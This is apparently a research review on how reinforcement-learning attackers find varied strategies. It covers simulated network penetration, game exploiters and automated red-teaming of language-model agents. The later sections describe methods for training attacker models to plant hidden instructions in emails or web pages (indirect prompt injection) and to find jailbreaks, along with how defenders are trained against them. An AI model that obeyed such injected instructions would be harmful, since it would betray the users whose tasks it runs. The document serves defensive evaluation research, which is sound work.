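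In the 2025 journal version, Yang, Liu and five co-authors moved to NASim networks of 35, 200 and 500 machines and reported nearly 35 percent fewer attack operations than earlier methods. The training curves for two of the three networks omit the earlier methods because they performed poorly, so the curves don't show how large CLAP's advantage was there. According to the publisher's press release, Frontiers Journals' *New AI Model Enhances Automated Cybersecurity Testing for Large-Scale Networks* (2025), existing methods typically handle about 100 machines.

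However, comparing the networks by number of machines exaggerates the difference in their action spaces. The 500-machine network has seven kinds of service and three kinds of process. If each has one matching attack and the agent has NASim's four kinds of scan, there are 14 actions per machine and 7,000 in all. The 100-machine CybORG network of Tran and colleagues had 4,646, so a network with five times as many machines would have only about 1.5 times as many actions. A spread over a few objectives is also too little evidence for the press release's claim that CLAP's diverse strategies ensure comprehensive protection.

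### Taking a curious agent apart

Many attack agents combine several improvements, which makes it hard to know whether exploration deserves the credit. Li, Yang and colleagues, in *An Intelligent Penetration Strategy for Power System Networks Using Reinforcement Learning*, removed the parts of their agent one at a time. The agent, SPIND-DQL, attacks a 20-machine network in CyberBattleSim, a Microsoft simulator that they adapted to resemble a power company's network. It extends DQN with five components:

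- NoisyNet, which adds learned random noise to the network's weights.
- A dueling architecture, which estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action.
- Prioritised replay, which learns more often from surprising experiences.
- The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which supplies an exploration bonus.
- Soft Q-learning, which adds an entropy bonus.

The baseline, called Rainbow in the paper, has only the first three. The study measured reward, the share of machines the attacker controlled, and the number of steps before the agent reached its first critical machine.

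| Agent | Average reward | Machines held | Steps to first critical machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SPIND-DQL | 7,150 | 26% | 98 |
| Without soft Q-learning | 6,400 | 22% | 135 |
| Without the dueling architecture | 6,300 | 23% | 140 |
| Without ICM | 6,150 | 21% | 150 |
| Without prioritised replay | 6,050 | 19% | 160 |
| Without NoisyNet | 5,900 | 18% | 175 |
| Rainbow baseline | 6,200 | 19% | 145 |

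Li and colleagues' agent lost the most reward when they removed NoisyNet and the least when they removed soft Q-learning, although they emphasise soft Q-learning and curiosity. NoisyNet is also an exploration method, so the table supports the importance of exploration, though not of curiosity in particular.

The table also shows the effect of adding each component to Rainbow separately. ICM alone (the agent without soft Q-learning) raised the reward by 200 points, while soft Q-learning alone (the agent without ICM) lowered it by 50. Adding both raised it by 950. Rewards varied by about 500 between the 20 seeds, so the gain of 200 could be chance, but the gain of 950 is too large for that. Curiosity may help only when the policy is also random enough to act on it, though the study didn't test this.

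The step counts should be read with caution because the paper limits an episode to 100 steps, yet nearly all the average times in the table are above 100. The paper also mentions 1,000 interaction steps per training iteration.

Another test comes closer to measuring whether the agent had learned more than one route. A defender repaired the three most exploited weaknesses every 50 steps. SPIND-DQL's reward fell from 7,150 to 4,500 and Rainbow's from 6,200 to 3,200. Li and colleagues suggest that SPIND-DQL found alternative paths after the defender closed its usual ones. It may instead have collected more of its reward before the first repair. Counting the routes it used after each repair would have distinguished between these explanations.

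### A faster attacker with fewer routes

In *The MAL Simulator*, Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (2026) directly observe a trained attacker narrowing its range of attacks, which few studies do. Their simulator runs on an attack graph, where each node is an attack step and the links show which steps make others possible. They modelled an emulated network of 37 virtual machines and made 30 variants, each with a different subset of the machines and about 800 attack steps. An attacker in the model can reach a machine's data without permission either through a software flaw or through guessed credentials.

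The PPO attacker was trained on 15 variants and compared with three simple search methods on the other 15. An episode ends when the attacker completes every step that carries a reward, and each unrewarded step subtracts a point, so the score mostly measures speed.

| Attacker | Average return on unseen variants |
|---|---|
| PPO | −301 |
| Breadth-first search | −717 |
| Random search | −736 |
| Depth-first search | −797 |

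The trained attacker wasted about 400 fewer steps than the best search method. It did almost as well on new variants as on familiar ones (−301 versus −288), so what it learned generalized within this family of networks.

The PPO attacker also preferred the software flaws, while the search methods used both kinds of attack about equally. This made sense because that route was quicker and gave the defender fewer steps to observe. Defenders trained against the search methods did much worse against the PPO attacker. Nyberg and colleagues suggest its choice of route as a cause, and its speed probably contributed too.

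Breadth-first search didn't favour either kind of attack, but it never reached a goal when a defender was active. The PPO attacker reached the most goals. For training, a defender needs a skilled attacker for each route. This simulator would suit a test of the exclusion method. The test would remove the reward for attacks through software flaws, train a second PPO attacker, and check whether a defender trained against both attackers does better.

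### Counting against a known list

Calculating the exact percentage of strategies that a search has found requires a complete list of them. On a small network, an attack graph can provide that list. Becker and colleagues describe earlier work by Hu and others that builds a network's full attack tree and then lets an agent choose the best path from it. This agent has no paths to discover, but the same tree could be used to grade an agent that never sees it. The list grows quickly with the size of the network, however. An attack that passes through ten subnets and can use either of two machines in each has 1,024 possible routes.

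Terranova, Lahmadi and Chrisment (2024), in *Leveraging Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Attack Paths*, report that their agents found 80 percent of the attack paths within 1,500 steps on networks they hadn't trained on. This is one of the few results expressed as a share of paths, but its meaning depends on how a path is defined. For example, *Projecting Latent RL Actions* (2026) scores a task called attack path prediction by the percentage of machines compromised, so an agent could score 100 percent by finding only one route to each machine.

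*Belief-State Engine* (2026) tests language-model agents on an attack graph small enough that one could list every route. The graph has 64 states, the number that six machines would have if each were either compromised or not, and six machines can be compromised in at most 720 different orders. Over 40 paired seeds, the proposed agent compromised 42.1 percent of the network and a simpler one 32.5 percent. These figures measure the share of machines compromised, not how many routes each agent found.

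Another approach is to compare the search results with the intended solutions to a set of puzzles. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting. Towards Neuro-Symbolic Vulnerability Hunting* (2026) does this for a program that draws up attack graphs using logical rules, without reinforcement learning. The program's paths included every kind of vulnerability needed for the known solution on 28 of 54 tasks, and none of them on 24. Average coverage was 53.7 percent, but only two tasks had partial coverage. The paper also classes 83.9 percent of the generated paths as noise because they don't match the known solution, though it warns that the known solution may not be the only one that works.

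Studies that count strategies often count sequences of actions, which can greatly inflate the number. *Trident* (2026) makes this possible to check because its attacks come from a known number of scripts. In one simulator, five scripted strategies produced at least 3,360 training runs, and 72.3 percent of them, or more than 2,400, had a unique sequence of action types. In CAGE 4, twelve scripted agents produced more than 8,000 sequences. A script may contain several routes, but it is unlikely to contain hundreds.

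The same problem affects *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), which ran four language models 100 times each against one target. It counted each unique sequence of attack phases as a strategy and found between 28 and 98 per model. GPT-4o-mini had 98, and its 56 successful runs all used different sequences. Because changing the order of phases was enough to create a new strategy, those 56 sequences don't necessarily correspond to 56 weaknesses in the target. According to the paper, the lowest figure, Claude's 28, shouldn't be compared with the others because that model ran at a different sampling temperature and some of its runs were cut short.

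A small set of actions limits the number of distinct attack paths. *Bounty Hunter* (2025), a system that imitates human intruders for training exercises, ran two versions of a scenario 1,000 times each and produced varying paths from four main actions, one of which had an alternative form. If no action repeats, four actions allow 64 ordered paths of one to four steps, and the alternative raises this to 113. Many of these wouldn't reach the goal. The variation is useful for training defenders to expect a different order, but most of it rearranges the same few techniques.

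### Games

Game researchers have worked on these problems for longer. In *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues at Electronic Arts sent PPO agents around a large three-dimensional map and rewarded them for reaching places they had seldom visited. The study measured how much of the map the agents reached. This can be enough for a game tester, since a player who gets into a closed area by any path has found a fault. But map coverage can't reveal an unfair way of winning. RAID, which came from the same company five years later, counts ways of scoring instead.

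An opponent that learns can also force an agent to change strategy. In 2019, AlphaStar's designers trained its main StarCraft II players together with agents called exploiters (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). Some exploiters played only against the current main players to find their weaknesses. When one of these exploiters succeeded or reached a time limit, a copy of it was added to the league, the pool of training opponents, and it restarted from a policy that imitated human players. The main players had to keep beating the old copies, so they couldn't fix one weakness by reopening another.

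After 44 days, AlphaStar's league contained almost 900 players, and AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of officially ranked human players. Neither figure measures how many distinct strategies the league found, because the ranking reflects strength and the 900 players are saved policies that may share strategies. Restarting from human play probably increased variety, because the starting policy already included many different openings. An agent that attacks networks has no comparable human data to start from unless someone records human testers.

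In the hide-and-seek experiments of Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, reported in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), two teams started from random behaviour in a simulated space with boxes and ramps. They were rewarded only for staying hidden or for finding the hiders. Up to six stages of strategy appeared over hundreds of millions of episodes. At first the seekers chased the hiders, who then learned to build shelters out of boxes. The seekers used ramps to climb in, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps away. Later the seekers learned to ride on top of a box to the shelter, until the hiders locked the boxes as well.

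Each successful defence stopped an old attack from earning reward, which had much the same effect as having a program exclude it. But a policy can forget attacks that no longer work. A weakness that a well-trained defender closes may still exist in the real system, so someone using this method for red-teaming needs to save policies from every stage.

MADRID, a 2024 method by Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, searches for situations in which a trained player does badly (*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Search*). It was tested on TiZero, an agent that performed very well in ordinary matches of a simulated football game. MADRID varied the starting positions of the players and the ball, looking for positions where an opposing policy did unexpectedly well. It stored these in an archive like that of MAP-Elites, with cells defined by the ball's location and which of several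 policies TiZero faced. The search found situations in which TiZero scored own goals and made offside errors. Each cell represents a situation, so people still had to decide which cells showed the same underlying mistake.

Archives have since been used in games between programs. In Core War, small programs fight for control of a simulated computer's memory. *DEI* (2026) searches for strong programs with MAP-Elites and describes each by two features: the share of memory it touches, and its length multiplied by its average lifespan. It then measures their quality against a separate group of human-written programs. Two programs with different tactics but the same feature values would compete for one cell, so the archive may hold fewer strategies than the search produced.

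### Repeated attacks on Go programs and processors

In Go, researchers blocked one attack strategy and then found another by training again. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained policies only to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). An early attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game too soon and won on a technicality of the scoring rules. After the researchers changed KataGo to prevent this, they trained a new attacker, which exploited KataGo's failure to see that a large ring of its own stones was in danger. It won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman strength. People learned to win the same way without a computer's help, which shows that the strategy was repeatable and not a peculiarity of one trained network.

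*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-constructed positions, several rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Most of the reliable new attacks were again variants of the ring strategy.

Repairing the defenders therefore changed the attack strategy once and afterwards mostly produced new versions of the same one. Counting successful attackers would overstate how varied the search was. The defenders had learned to resist particular examples but not the general idea, so the old kind of attack still worked best and training returned to it. Excluding every ring attack might have revealed whether KataGo had other serious weaknesses.

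AutoCAT, from 2022, used reinforcement learning to find attacks on processor caches (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, *AutoCAT*). A cache is a small, fast memory, and programs that share one can sometimes learn each other's secrets from how long their own memory requests take. AutoCAT turns this into a guessing game in which the agent earns a reward for guessing the other program's secret correctly. Repeating the search on many cache designs and defences produced different attacks, including one that evaded an existing kind of detection and leaked information up to 71 percent faster than comparable attacks. That speed was measured on real processors, so the strategy also worked outside the simulator.

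### From the simulator to a real system

Most of the network studies have no such test. In NASim, an attack on a service is a single action with a fixed chance of success, between 80 and 90 percent in the solar-plant model. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator doesn't reproduce power-system protocols, and that taking over a control machine in it means gaining administrator access and has no effect on physical equipment. Attacks that depend on such details can't appear in these simulators, however well the agent explores.

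Other weaknesses appear because the designers assumed them. Nyberg and colleagues built their model from an inventory of the machines, which didn't list software flaws, so they assumed every machine had one. Their trained attacker then favoured attacks that used these flaws. That is sensible within the model, but it isn't evidence that the 37 machines have such flaws. Nyberg and colleagues also say they haven't compared the simulator's behaviour with the emulated network's.

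Simulators can also contain mistakes. In hide-and-seek, seekers could ride on boxes because the simulation let an agent push itself along without touching the floor. Some agents also used faults in the simulated physics to force ramps through the outer walls or launch themselves into the air. The experiment in *Belief-State Engine* had to leave out one action, patching a machine, because the simulator never implemented its effects. A program that looks for unusual behaviour will tend to find such faults and may count each as a distinct strategy. A physics fault is a useful finding for a game tester, because players will use the same software, but a network owner would get a false alarm about an attack that works only in the simulator.

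Useless actions make a count of distinct strategies less reliable. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) examined two leading defenders from the second CAGE challenge and the scripted attackers they faced. Roughly 40 percent of the attackers' service scans targeted machines they had already scanned, and 40 to 45 percent of their attempts to raise access targeted machines where they already had full access. The trained defenders also wasted actions. About 56 percent of one defender's actions were attempts to remove an intruder, but hardly any of these targeted a machine where removal could work. A count of strategies could leave out most of this waste by comparing only the actions that change the state.

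The reward can also narrow the search. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness*, Shaikh, Bastian and Shah (2026) use a language model to plan attacks in CAGE 4 and train a PPO agent to carry them out. The agent receives 5 points for gaining access to a machine, 1 point for an action that matches the plan, and −0.3 for one that doesn't. Replacing five planned actions with unplanned ones therefore lowers the total by 6.5 points, more than the reward for gaining access to a machine. This gives the agent little incentive to try actions outside the plan. Such guidance may still be necessary, since Shaikh and colleagues found that language models alone couldn't sustain a long attack.

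The most reliable way to check a strategy is to repeat it on something closer to the real system than the simulator. Becker and colleagues rebuilt their scenarios with small physical computers to provide a benchmark. For a larger network, a tester could run each distinct strategy on virtual machines, which takes much less time than training on them. The test should include strategies that looked weak in simulation, because their simulated success rates may be wrong.

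It is also unclear how repeatable the published scores are. Claypoole and colleagues ran each CAGE configuration 1,000 times and confirmed the general pattern of the official results, but couldn't reproduce the numbers. Testing one trained agent many times also doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. The PPO attacker's score in the MAL Simulator has a narrow margin of error, about 10 points either way, but this reflects how one attacker's score varied over 150 test episodes and doesn't show which route a newly trained attacker would prefer. If each training run had a one-in-five chance of settling on guessed credentials, there would be about a one-in-three chance that five runs would all miss that route.

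## Evidence from attacks on language-model agents

With language models, researchers can directly test whether a varied search for attacks is worthwhile. They can train a model to resist the attacks that a search found, then try attacks that the search missed. If the search was too narrow, the trained model should do badly against the missed attacks.

The most relevant targets are agents, language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email, calendars and payments. An agent has to read material written by strangers, who can hide instructions in it. Researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. To find weaknesses before deployment, they train a second language model, the attacker, to write the hidden text. A sandbox places the text in a simulated email or web page and gives the agent an ordinary task from its user. The attacker receives a reward of 1 if the agent carries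 out the hidden instruction and 0 otherwise.

Against a language-model agent, the attacker's action is a whole text. There are few new states to reach, unlike on a network, where the attacker takes over one machine after another, so a bonus for new states is of little use. Finding varied attacks requires comparing the texts with each other, which is difficult because two texts can use the same trick in entirely different words.

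Defence is also harder for an agent than for a chatbot. A chatbot can refuse a harmful request from its user, but an agent that stops whenever it reads something suspicious leaves its user's task unfinished. The agent has to ignore an instruction hidden in an email, for example, and still use the rest of the email. A low attack success rate is therefore a good result only if the agent still completes the user's task.

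### A stronger attacker can give a weaker defender

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first compares two existing methods for training attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Both use GRPO, which scores each text relative to the others in its group, and include measures against mode collapse. Each attacker trained for 250 steps on 560 simulated tasks, against two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each task paired a user request with a hidden instruction.

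They kept every attack text that worked and used the collection to train defenders in two ways. In supervised training, the model learns to copy what it did when the material contained no hidden instruction. In reinforcement learning, it earns a reward for finishing the user's task without carrying out the hidden instruction.

The test used 40 other tasks and three kinds of attack that were absent from the attackers' training. One used fixed texts. The other two searched for a new text for each task, with about 250 attempts, and one of them kept a MAP-Elites-style archive. The table gives the highest of the three attack success rates for each defender. The last column is for PIPETTE, the researchers' own method.

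| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B** | | | |
| Training tasks broken | 33.39% | 68.75% | 70.54% |
| Successful texts collected | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Worst case after reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Worst case after supervised training | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | |
| Training tasks broken | 25.18% | 27.32% | 41.07% |
| Successful texts collected | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
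| Worst case after reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Worst case after supervised training | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke twice as many training tasks as RL-Hammer and supplied far more attacks for training a defender. But with reinforcement learning, the defender trained on PISmith's attacks failed on 19 of the 40 test tasks, compared with 11 for the defender trained on RL-Hammer's attacks. PISmith's defenders also did worse in both Llama settings. With supervised training on Qwen3-4B, PISmith's defender did better, with a failure rate of 12.5 percent compared with 15.0 percent for RL-Hammer's.

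Each of the 40 tasks accounts for 2.5 percentage points, so PISmith and RL-Hammer differ by only one or two tasks in three of the four comparisons, and by eight in the fourth. If the two defenders were equally good and each faced its own random sample of 40 tasks, a gap of eight or more would still appear a little less than one time in ten. The results show that a higher attack success rate doesn't guarantee a better defender, but they are weak evidence that it usually produces a worse one.

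The 40 tasks weren't a random sample either. Because the searches were resource-intensive, He and colleagues chose tasks on which fixed attacks had already succeeded against the undefended Qwen3-4B. The percentages are therefore results from a stress test and don't measure how often an agent would fail in general.

The supervised defenders were less useful in practice than the table suggests. Without any attack, the original Llama model completed 40 percent of its users' tasks, but only 15 percent after supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks. Some of its resistance to attacks may have come from doing less overall.

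### PIPETTE's dictionary of strategies

PISmith produced more successful attacks (7,132 versus 4,282), but He and colleagues suspected that it had applied the same few strategies to more tasks, so a defender might learn less from its attacks. PISmith's entropy bonus, which encourages exploration, shrinks once the attacker succeeds often enough. RL-Hammer's diversity rewards compare the texts of attacks. The RL-Hammer paper reported that the attacker could earn these rewards by changing the wording or adding irrelevant text while keeping the same strategy.

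PIPETTE instead compares explanations of how the attacks work. It builds a dictionary of strategies in three steps:

1. A language model reads each successful text and explains, without mentioning the particular task, how it redirected the agent. A text that combines several tricks gets several explanations.
2. An embedding model turns each explanation into a list of numbers.
3. An algorithm looks for 32 basic patterns from which it can rebuild all the explanations, using only a few patterns for each.

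If X holds the explanations, D the patterns and Γ the amount of each pattern in each explanation, the third step minimises

½ · ‖X − DΓ‖² + α · ‖Γ‖₁.

The first term is the error in rebuilding the explanations. The second term grows with the total size of the entries in Γ, which pushes most of them to zero. A language model then names and describes each pattern. For instance, one pattern covers attacks that make false claims about the progress of the user's task.

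To judge a new attack, the program finds the five patterns that contribute most to its explanation. Another language model grades how completely these patterns account for the attack, and the program converts the grade to an explainability score E between 0 and 1. The attacker's coverage reward is

r = s · (1 − E),

where s is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. A successful attack with a score of 0.25 earns 0.75, while a paraphrase of a known strategy should score close to 1 and earn almost nothing. An unusual text that fails also earns nothing, so the attacker can't collect this reward by writing nonsense.

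Every 25 steps, the program rebuilds the dictionary from the old explanations and any new ones that scored below 0.5. It leaves out the more familiar new explanations so that a popular strategy doesn't take up most of the patterns. It keeps the old explanations so that the attacker can't drop a strategy for a while and then collect the reward for it again.

Old strategies still have value under this coverage reward because every successful attack earns the ordinary reward, whereas RAID's exclusion rule makes them worthless. PIPETTE compares each reward separately within a group of six texts. If all six succeed, none has an advantage on the ordinary reward, so ordinary GRPO would learn nothing from the group, but PIPETTE can still learn from differences in the coverage reward. The coverage reward therefore has the most influence where the attacker already succeeds every time.

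### Does the dictionary explain the better defenders?

As the table shows, defenders trained on PIPETTE's attacks had the lowest worst-case rate in all four settings. To see whether variety was the reason, He and colleagues built dictionaries from the attacks of all three methods and scored how well each dictionary explained one family of attacks that none of the attackers had trained on. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 and PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. For Llama, the figures were 0.35 and 0.77. PISmith's score stopped rising or drifted down after the first 50 steps. These scores are not attack success rates.

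The scores are consistent with PIPETTE having found more strategies, but they come from only one family of unseen attacks. They also use the kind of measure that PIPETTE's attacker trained on, and nobody has checked the grading model against human judgement. Since every dictionary starts with 32 patterns, a dictionary's size doesn't show how many strategies an attacker found.

PIPETTE's attacker also trained on 12 tasks at each step, while the other two trained on four. Over 250 steps it therefore trained on tasks three times as often, which could by itself lead it to break more tasks and find more varied attacks. He et al. acknowledge the differences in sampling and in the number of attacks collected. They say poor coverage of strategies is a likely cause of the weaker defenders, but that they haven't shown it is the only one. A cleaner test would give every attacker the same tasks equally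 often and train each defender on the same number of attacks.

The complete system also changes how the defender learns. The defender first reasons about whether the material contains an instruction and whether each planned action serves the user. During training, the system also compares how likely the defender is to write each word when told to ignore the hidden text and when told to obey it. Words that are more likely when it is told to ignore the text earn extra reward.

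Against the stronger of the two searches, this reduced the attack success rate from 70 to 5 percent on Qwen3.6-27B and from 92.5 to 10 percent on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. With SecOPD, an existing defence for the Qwen model, the rate was 30 percent. The defended models completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. The system as a whole worked well, but these results don't show how much the varied attacks contributed. The searches used a small attacking model, so a stronger one might succeed more often.

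### Measuring how far an attacker narrows

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured how much variety an attacker loses during training, a question that the comparison of attackers in *PIPETTE* leaves open. It used a simpler task, in which the attacker sends a single message to a chat model. The attacker was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and the defender was Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. In each of 12 rounds, the attacker was updated twice and the defender once. The attacker was rewarded only for success.

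The measure, Attack Diversity Retention, compares attacks written for the same harmful request. The attacker writes eight messages for each request b, and d(b) is the average distance between their embeddings. The retention is

Σ d(b) after training / Σ d(b) before training,

with the sums over all requests. A value of 1 means that the attacks are as spread out as they were at the start, and 0.75 means that a quarter of the spread has gone. The last column of the table gives the share of requests for which the attacker's first message succeeded against the original defender.

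| Run | Retention, round 4 | Round 8 | Round 12 | First-attempt success, start to round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 4% to 85% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0% to 58% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0% to 77% |

All three attackers lost 37 to 39 percent of their variety while becoming far more successful. In two runs, variety first rose above the untrained attacker's level, and in run 1 the success rate had already reached 42 percent at round 4, before any variety was lost. It therefore seems wiser to save attacks from throughout training, as He and colleagues did, than to use only the final attacker.

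With eight attempts allowed per request, every attacker succeeded on every request by the end, so that success rate alone would have shown neither the difference between the attackers nor the loss of variety.

The size of the loss is less certain than the agreement between the runs suggests. All three runs used the same 25 comparable requests. Tava stopped training after seeing that all three measurements had fallen clearly below 0.75, and stopping on that basis tends to exaggerate the effect. The messages also grew longer, to about twice their length in two runs, and longer messages had embeddings that were closer together even before training. After a rough correction for length, retention was between 0.68 and 0.72. These figures are still below 1, but they no longer show with confidence that a quarter of the variety was lost.

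Retention also does not show how many strategies remain. Runs 1 and 3 had almost the same retention, but a program that sorted the successful attacks into seven broad families found different distributions. At the end of run 1, one family made up 79 percent of successes. In run 3, the same family made up only 32 percent, and three others had substantial shares. The attacker in run 1 had come to depend on a single family, while the attacker in run 3 used several but wrote more uniform messages within them. The run 3 attacker would be much more useful to someone who wants to repair different weaknesses.

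### What causes the narrowing?

Tava's follow-up tested whether the learning defender was responsible by comparing attackers trained against a learning defender and a fixed one. After 12 attacker updates, retention was 0.891 with the learning defender and 0.496 with the fixed one. After 24 updates, it was 0.552 and 0.519. A learning defender may therefore delay the narrowing, but it didn't prevent it. Halving the attacker's learning rate left more variety (0.705) but made the attacker less successful.

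Even the delay is uncertain. The first two versions had identical settings until the first defender update, which came after the attacker's second update, yet their retention already differed by 0.16 at that point. Each version was run only once, so part of the later gap could also be due to chance.

From the first update onward, successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks. A new attack that resembled an earlier success worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than one that resembled an earlier failure. By the end, more than 80 percent of the messages in the first two versions began with the same four words. These results are consistent with the idea that rewarding only success strengthens whatever already works, as in the calculation with two office routes. But the follow-up didn't measure whether an update made particular successful messages more likely, so it doesn't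 establish the cause.

If the reward is responsible, making the defender learn isn't enough, and the remedy has to change what the attacker gains from repeating itself.

### Rewarding novelty and sampling by reward

An early remedy was to add a reward for messages that differ from previous ones. Hong and colleagues (2024) did this with PPO and called the method curiosity-driven red-teaming. It did poorly in later tests. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) ran it and several other methods against a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen chat model, generating 1,024 messages with each. The researchers then grouped the successful messages by embedding similarity and counted the groups.

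| Method | Success rate | Distinct groups |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 91.7% | 3 |
| PPO with a novelty reward | 36.8% | 4 |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% | 33 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 75 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

The novelty reward cut PPO's successes by more than half and added only about one group. The GFlowNet, which is trained to write each message with a probability proportional to its reward, found more groups without succeeding less often. Rainbow Teaming is an archive method with a fixed grid of topics and styles.

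Jailbreak-R1 was a larger model that Kwon and colleagues used as released, without training it on this target. Nearly every one of its roughly 75 successes formed its own group, so it found few groups because it rarely succeeded, not because it repeated itself. With ten times as many attempts, it might have found many more groups, whereas PPO found only three in over 900 successes.

Stable-GFlowNet changes how the attacker learns. An ordinary GFlowNet of this kind minimises

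( log Z + log π(y) − log R(y) )²,

where π(y) is the probability of message y, R(y) its reward, and Z the total reward of all possible messages. The total is impossible to calculate, so the program has to learn an estimate during training, and a poor estimate can make the attacker collapse onto a few messages. Kwon and colleagues compare two messages instead and minimise

[ log( π(y₁) / π(y₂) ) − log( R(y₁) / R(y₂) ) ]².

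The total, Z, is the same for both messages, so it cancels and training doesn't require its value. If one message has a reward of 0.8 and the other 0.4, the attacker learns to write the first twice as often. Kwon and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained attacker would end up with the same probabilities under either formula.

They also made two changes to deal with unreliable rewards. The program ignores pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, because the difference may be noise. It also gives no reward to messages whose least likely words are too improbable, because the model that scores harmfulness sometimes gives gibberish a moderate score, which can lead the attacker to write it.

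Most of the improvement seems to have come from this second change. Without any check on the language, neither the old formula nor the new one found a successful attack. The old formula found 14 groups with the usual penalty for straying from the original model, and 67 with the new check. Replacing the formula raised this to 108, and ignoring similar rewards raised it to 121. The usual penalty had kept the attacker close to messages that the original model would have written. Other methods could probably benefit from the new check alone.

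A count of groups depends on how similar two messages must be to belong together. Kwon and colleagues avoided this problem in another test by training one copy of the target to refuse the GFlowNet's attacks and another to refuse Stable-GFlowNet's. Of Stable-GFlowNet's attacks, 22.5 percent still worked on the copy trained against the GFlowNet, while only 0.03 percent of the GFlowNet's attacks worked on the copy trained against Stable-GFlowNet. Stable-GFlowNet had evidently found most of what the older method found, along with attacks that the older method missed.

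The advantage was smaller on Google's Gemma3-4B, which the attacker hadn't trained against. Stable-GFlowNet found 35 groups on average and Rainbow Teaming found 31, with wide variation between runs.

### Closing each weakness before the next search

A different remedy leaves the attacker's learning rule alone and changes the target. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, repeat the following steps for about five rounds:

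1. Train an attacker against the target, here with a GFlowNet.
2. Train the target to refuse the attacks found so far.
3. Return the attacker to its original state, clear its memory, and start again.

After the last round, the final defender is trained on the attacks from all rounds. This procedure resembles training agents one at a time and excluding earlier strategies, but nobody has to write a rule for what counts as similar to an earlier strategy, because an attack stops earning reward once the target has learned to refuse it.

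How broadly the target learns to refuse an attack determines what counts as a different strategy. If it learns to refuse only the exact wording, the attacker can reuse the attack by paraphrasing it. If it learns to refuse too much, the attacker may never look for some weaknesses that the original target still has. Attacks from late rounds may also work only on the altered target, so evaluating the original system requires testing each attack on it.

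In Tava, a learning defender only delayed the narrowing of attacks. Active Attacks may have had a different result because other steps in its method differ. It starts a new attacker each round, whereas Tava kept training the same one. Tava's defender also learned from at most 64 attacks at a time, in about 12 small steps. Finally, Tava measured the variety of a single attacker's attacks, whereas Active Attacks combines the attacks of several, so its collection could be broad even if each attacker's range is narrow. No experiment has yet tested these explanations separately.

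Yun and colleagues tested defenders against attacks from six methods, including their own, Active Attacks. Averaged over four target models, defenders trained on Active Attacks resisted 99.7 percent of attacks. Those trained on attacks from a GFlowNet without the repeated rounds resisted 91.0 percent, and those trained on attacks from PPO with a novelty reward resisted 82.9 percent. Periodically training the target added 1 hour and 18 minutes, or about 6 percent, to more than 22 hours of computing time.

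They also tested each GFlowNet version's attacks on a target trained on the other's attacks. Attacks from Active Attacks worked 31.28 percent of the time on the target trained against the ordinary GFlowNet. The ordinary GFlowNet's attacks worked only 0.07 percent of the time on the target trained against Active Attacks. These figures come from different attackers facing different targets, so they don't measure improvement on the same test, although the paper's abstract describes them as an improvement from 0.07 to 31.28 percent, a relative gain of more than 400 times. The gap does show that the repeated rounds found weaknesses that the single search missed.

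Yun and colleagues also used attacks found on a 1.5-billion-parameter model to train nine larger models from three families, which then resisted between 97 and 99 percent of attacks. When trained on attacks from the ordinary GFlowNet, the models resisted between 56 and nearly 100 percent. A developer could therefore search for attacks on a small model, where each attempt takes less computing, and use them to train a large one. It is uncertain whether this would work for agents, because these tests involved harmful questions to chat models.

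### Different measures of variety

Yun and colleagues noticed that text distance could make a narrow search look broad. PPO with a novelty reward and the ordinary GFlowNet both scored fairly well on it, although many of their attacks fell into the same few categories of harm. Yun's team therefore also measured how often two attacks belonged to different categories, and Active Attacks was clearly more varied by this measure. *CoFiBreak* notes that an attack's aim also confounds text distance, since two attacks can look different merely because they ask for different things.

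However, a category of harm is also an aim, so an attacker could cover every category with the same trick and still score highly on the category measure. That measure may be right for a developer who wants to know which topics a chat model handles badly. For an agent, the trick usually matters more, since an attacker can use the same hidden message to request a payment or a private file. Tava's measure avoids the problem by comparing attacks with the same aim, and PIPETTE partly avoids it by removing the task from each explanation.

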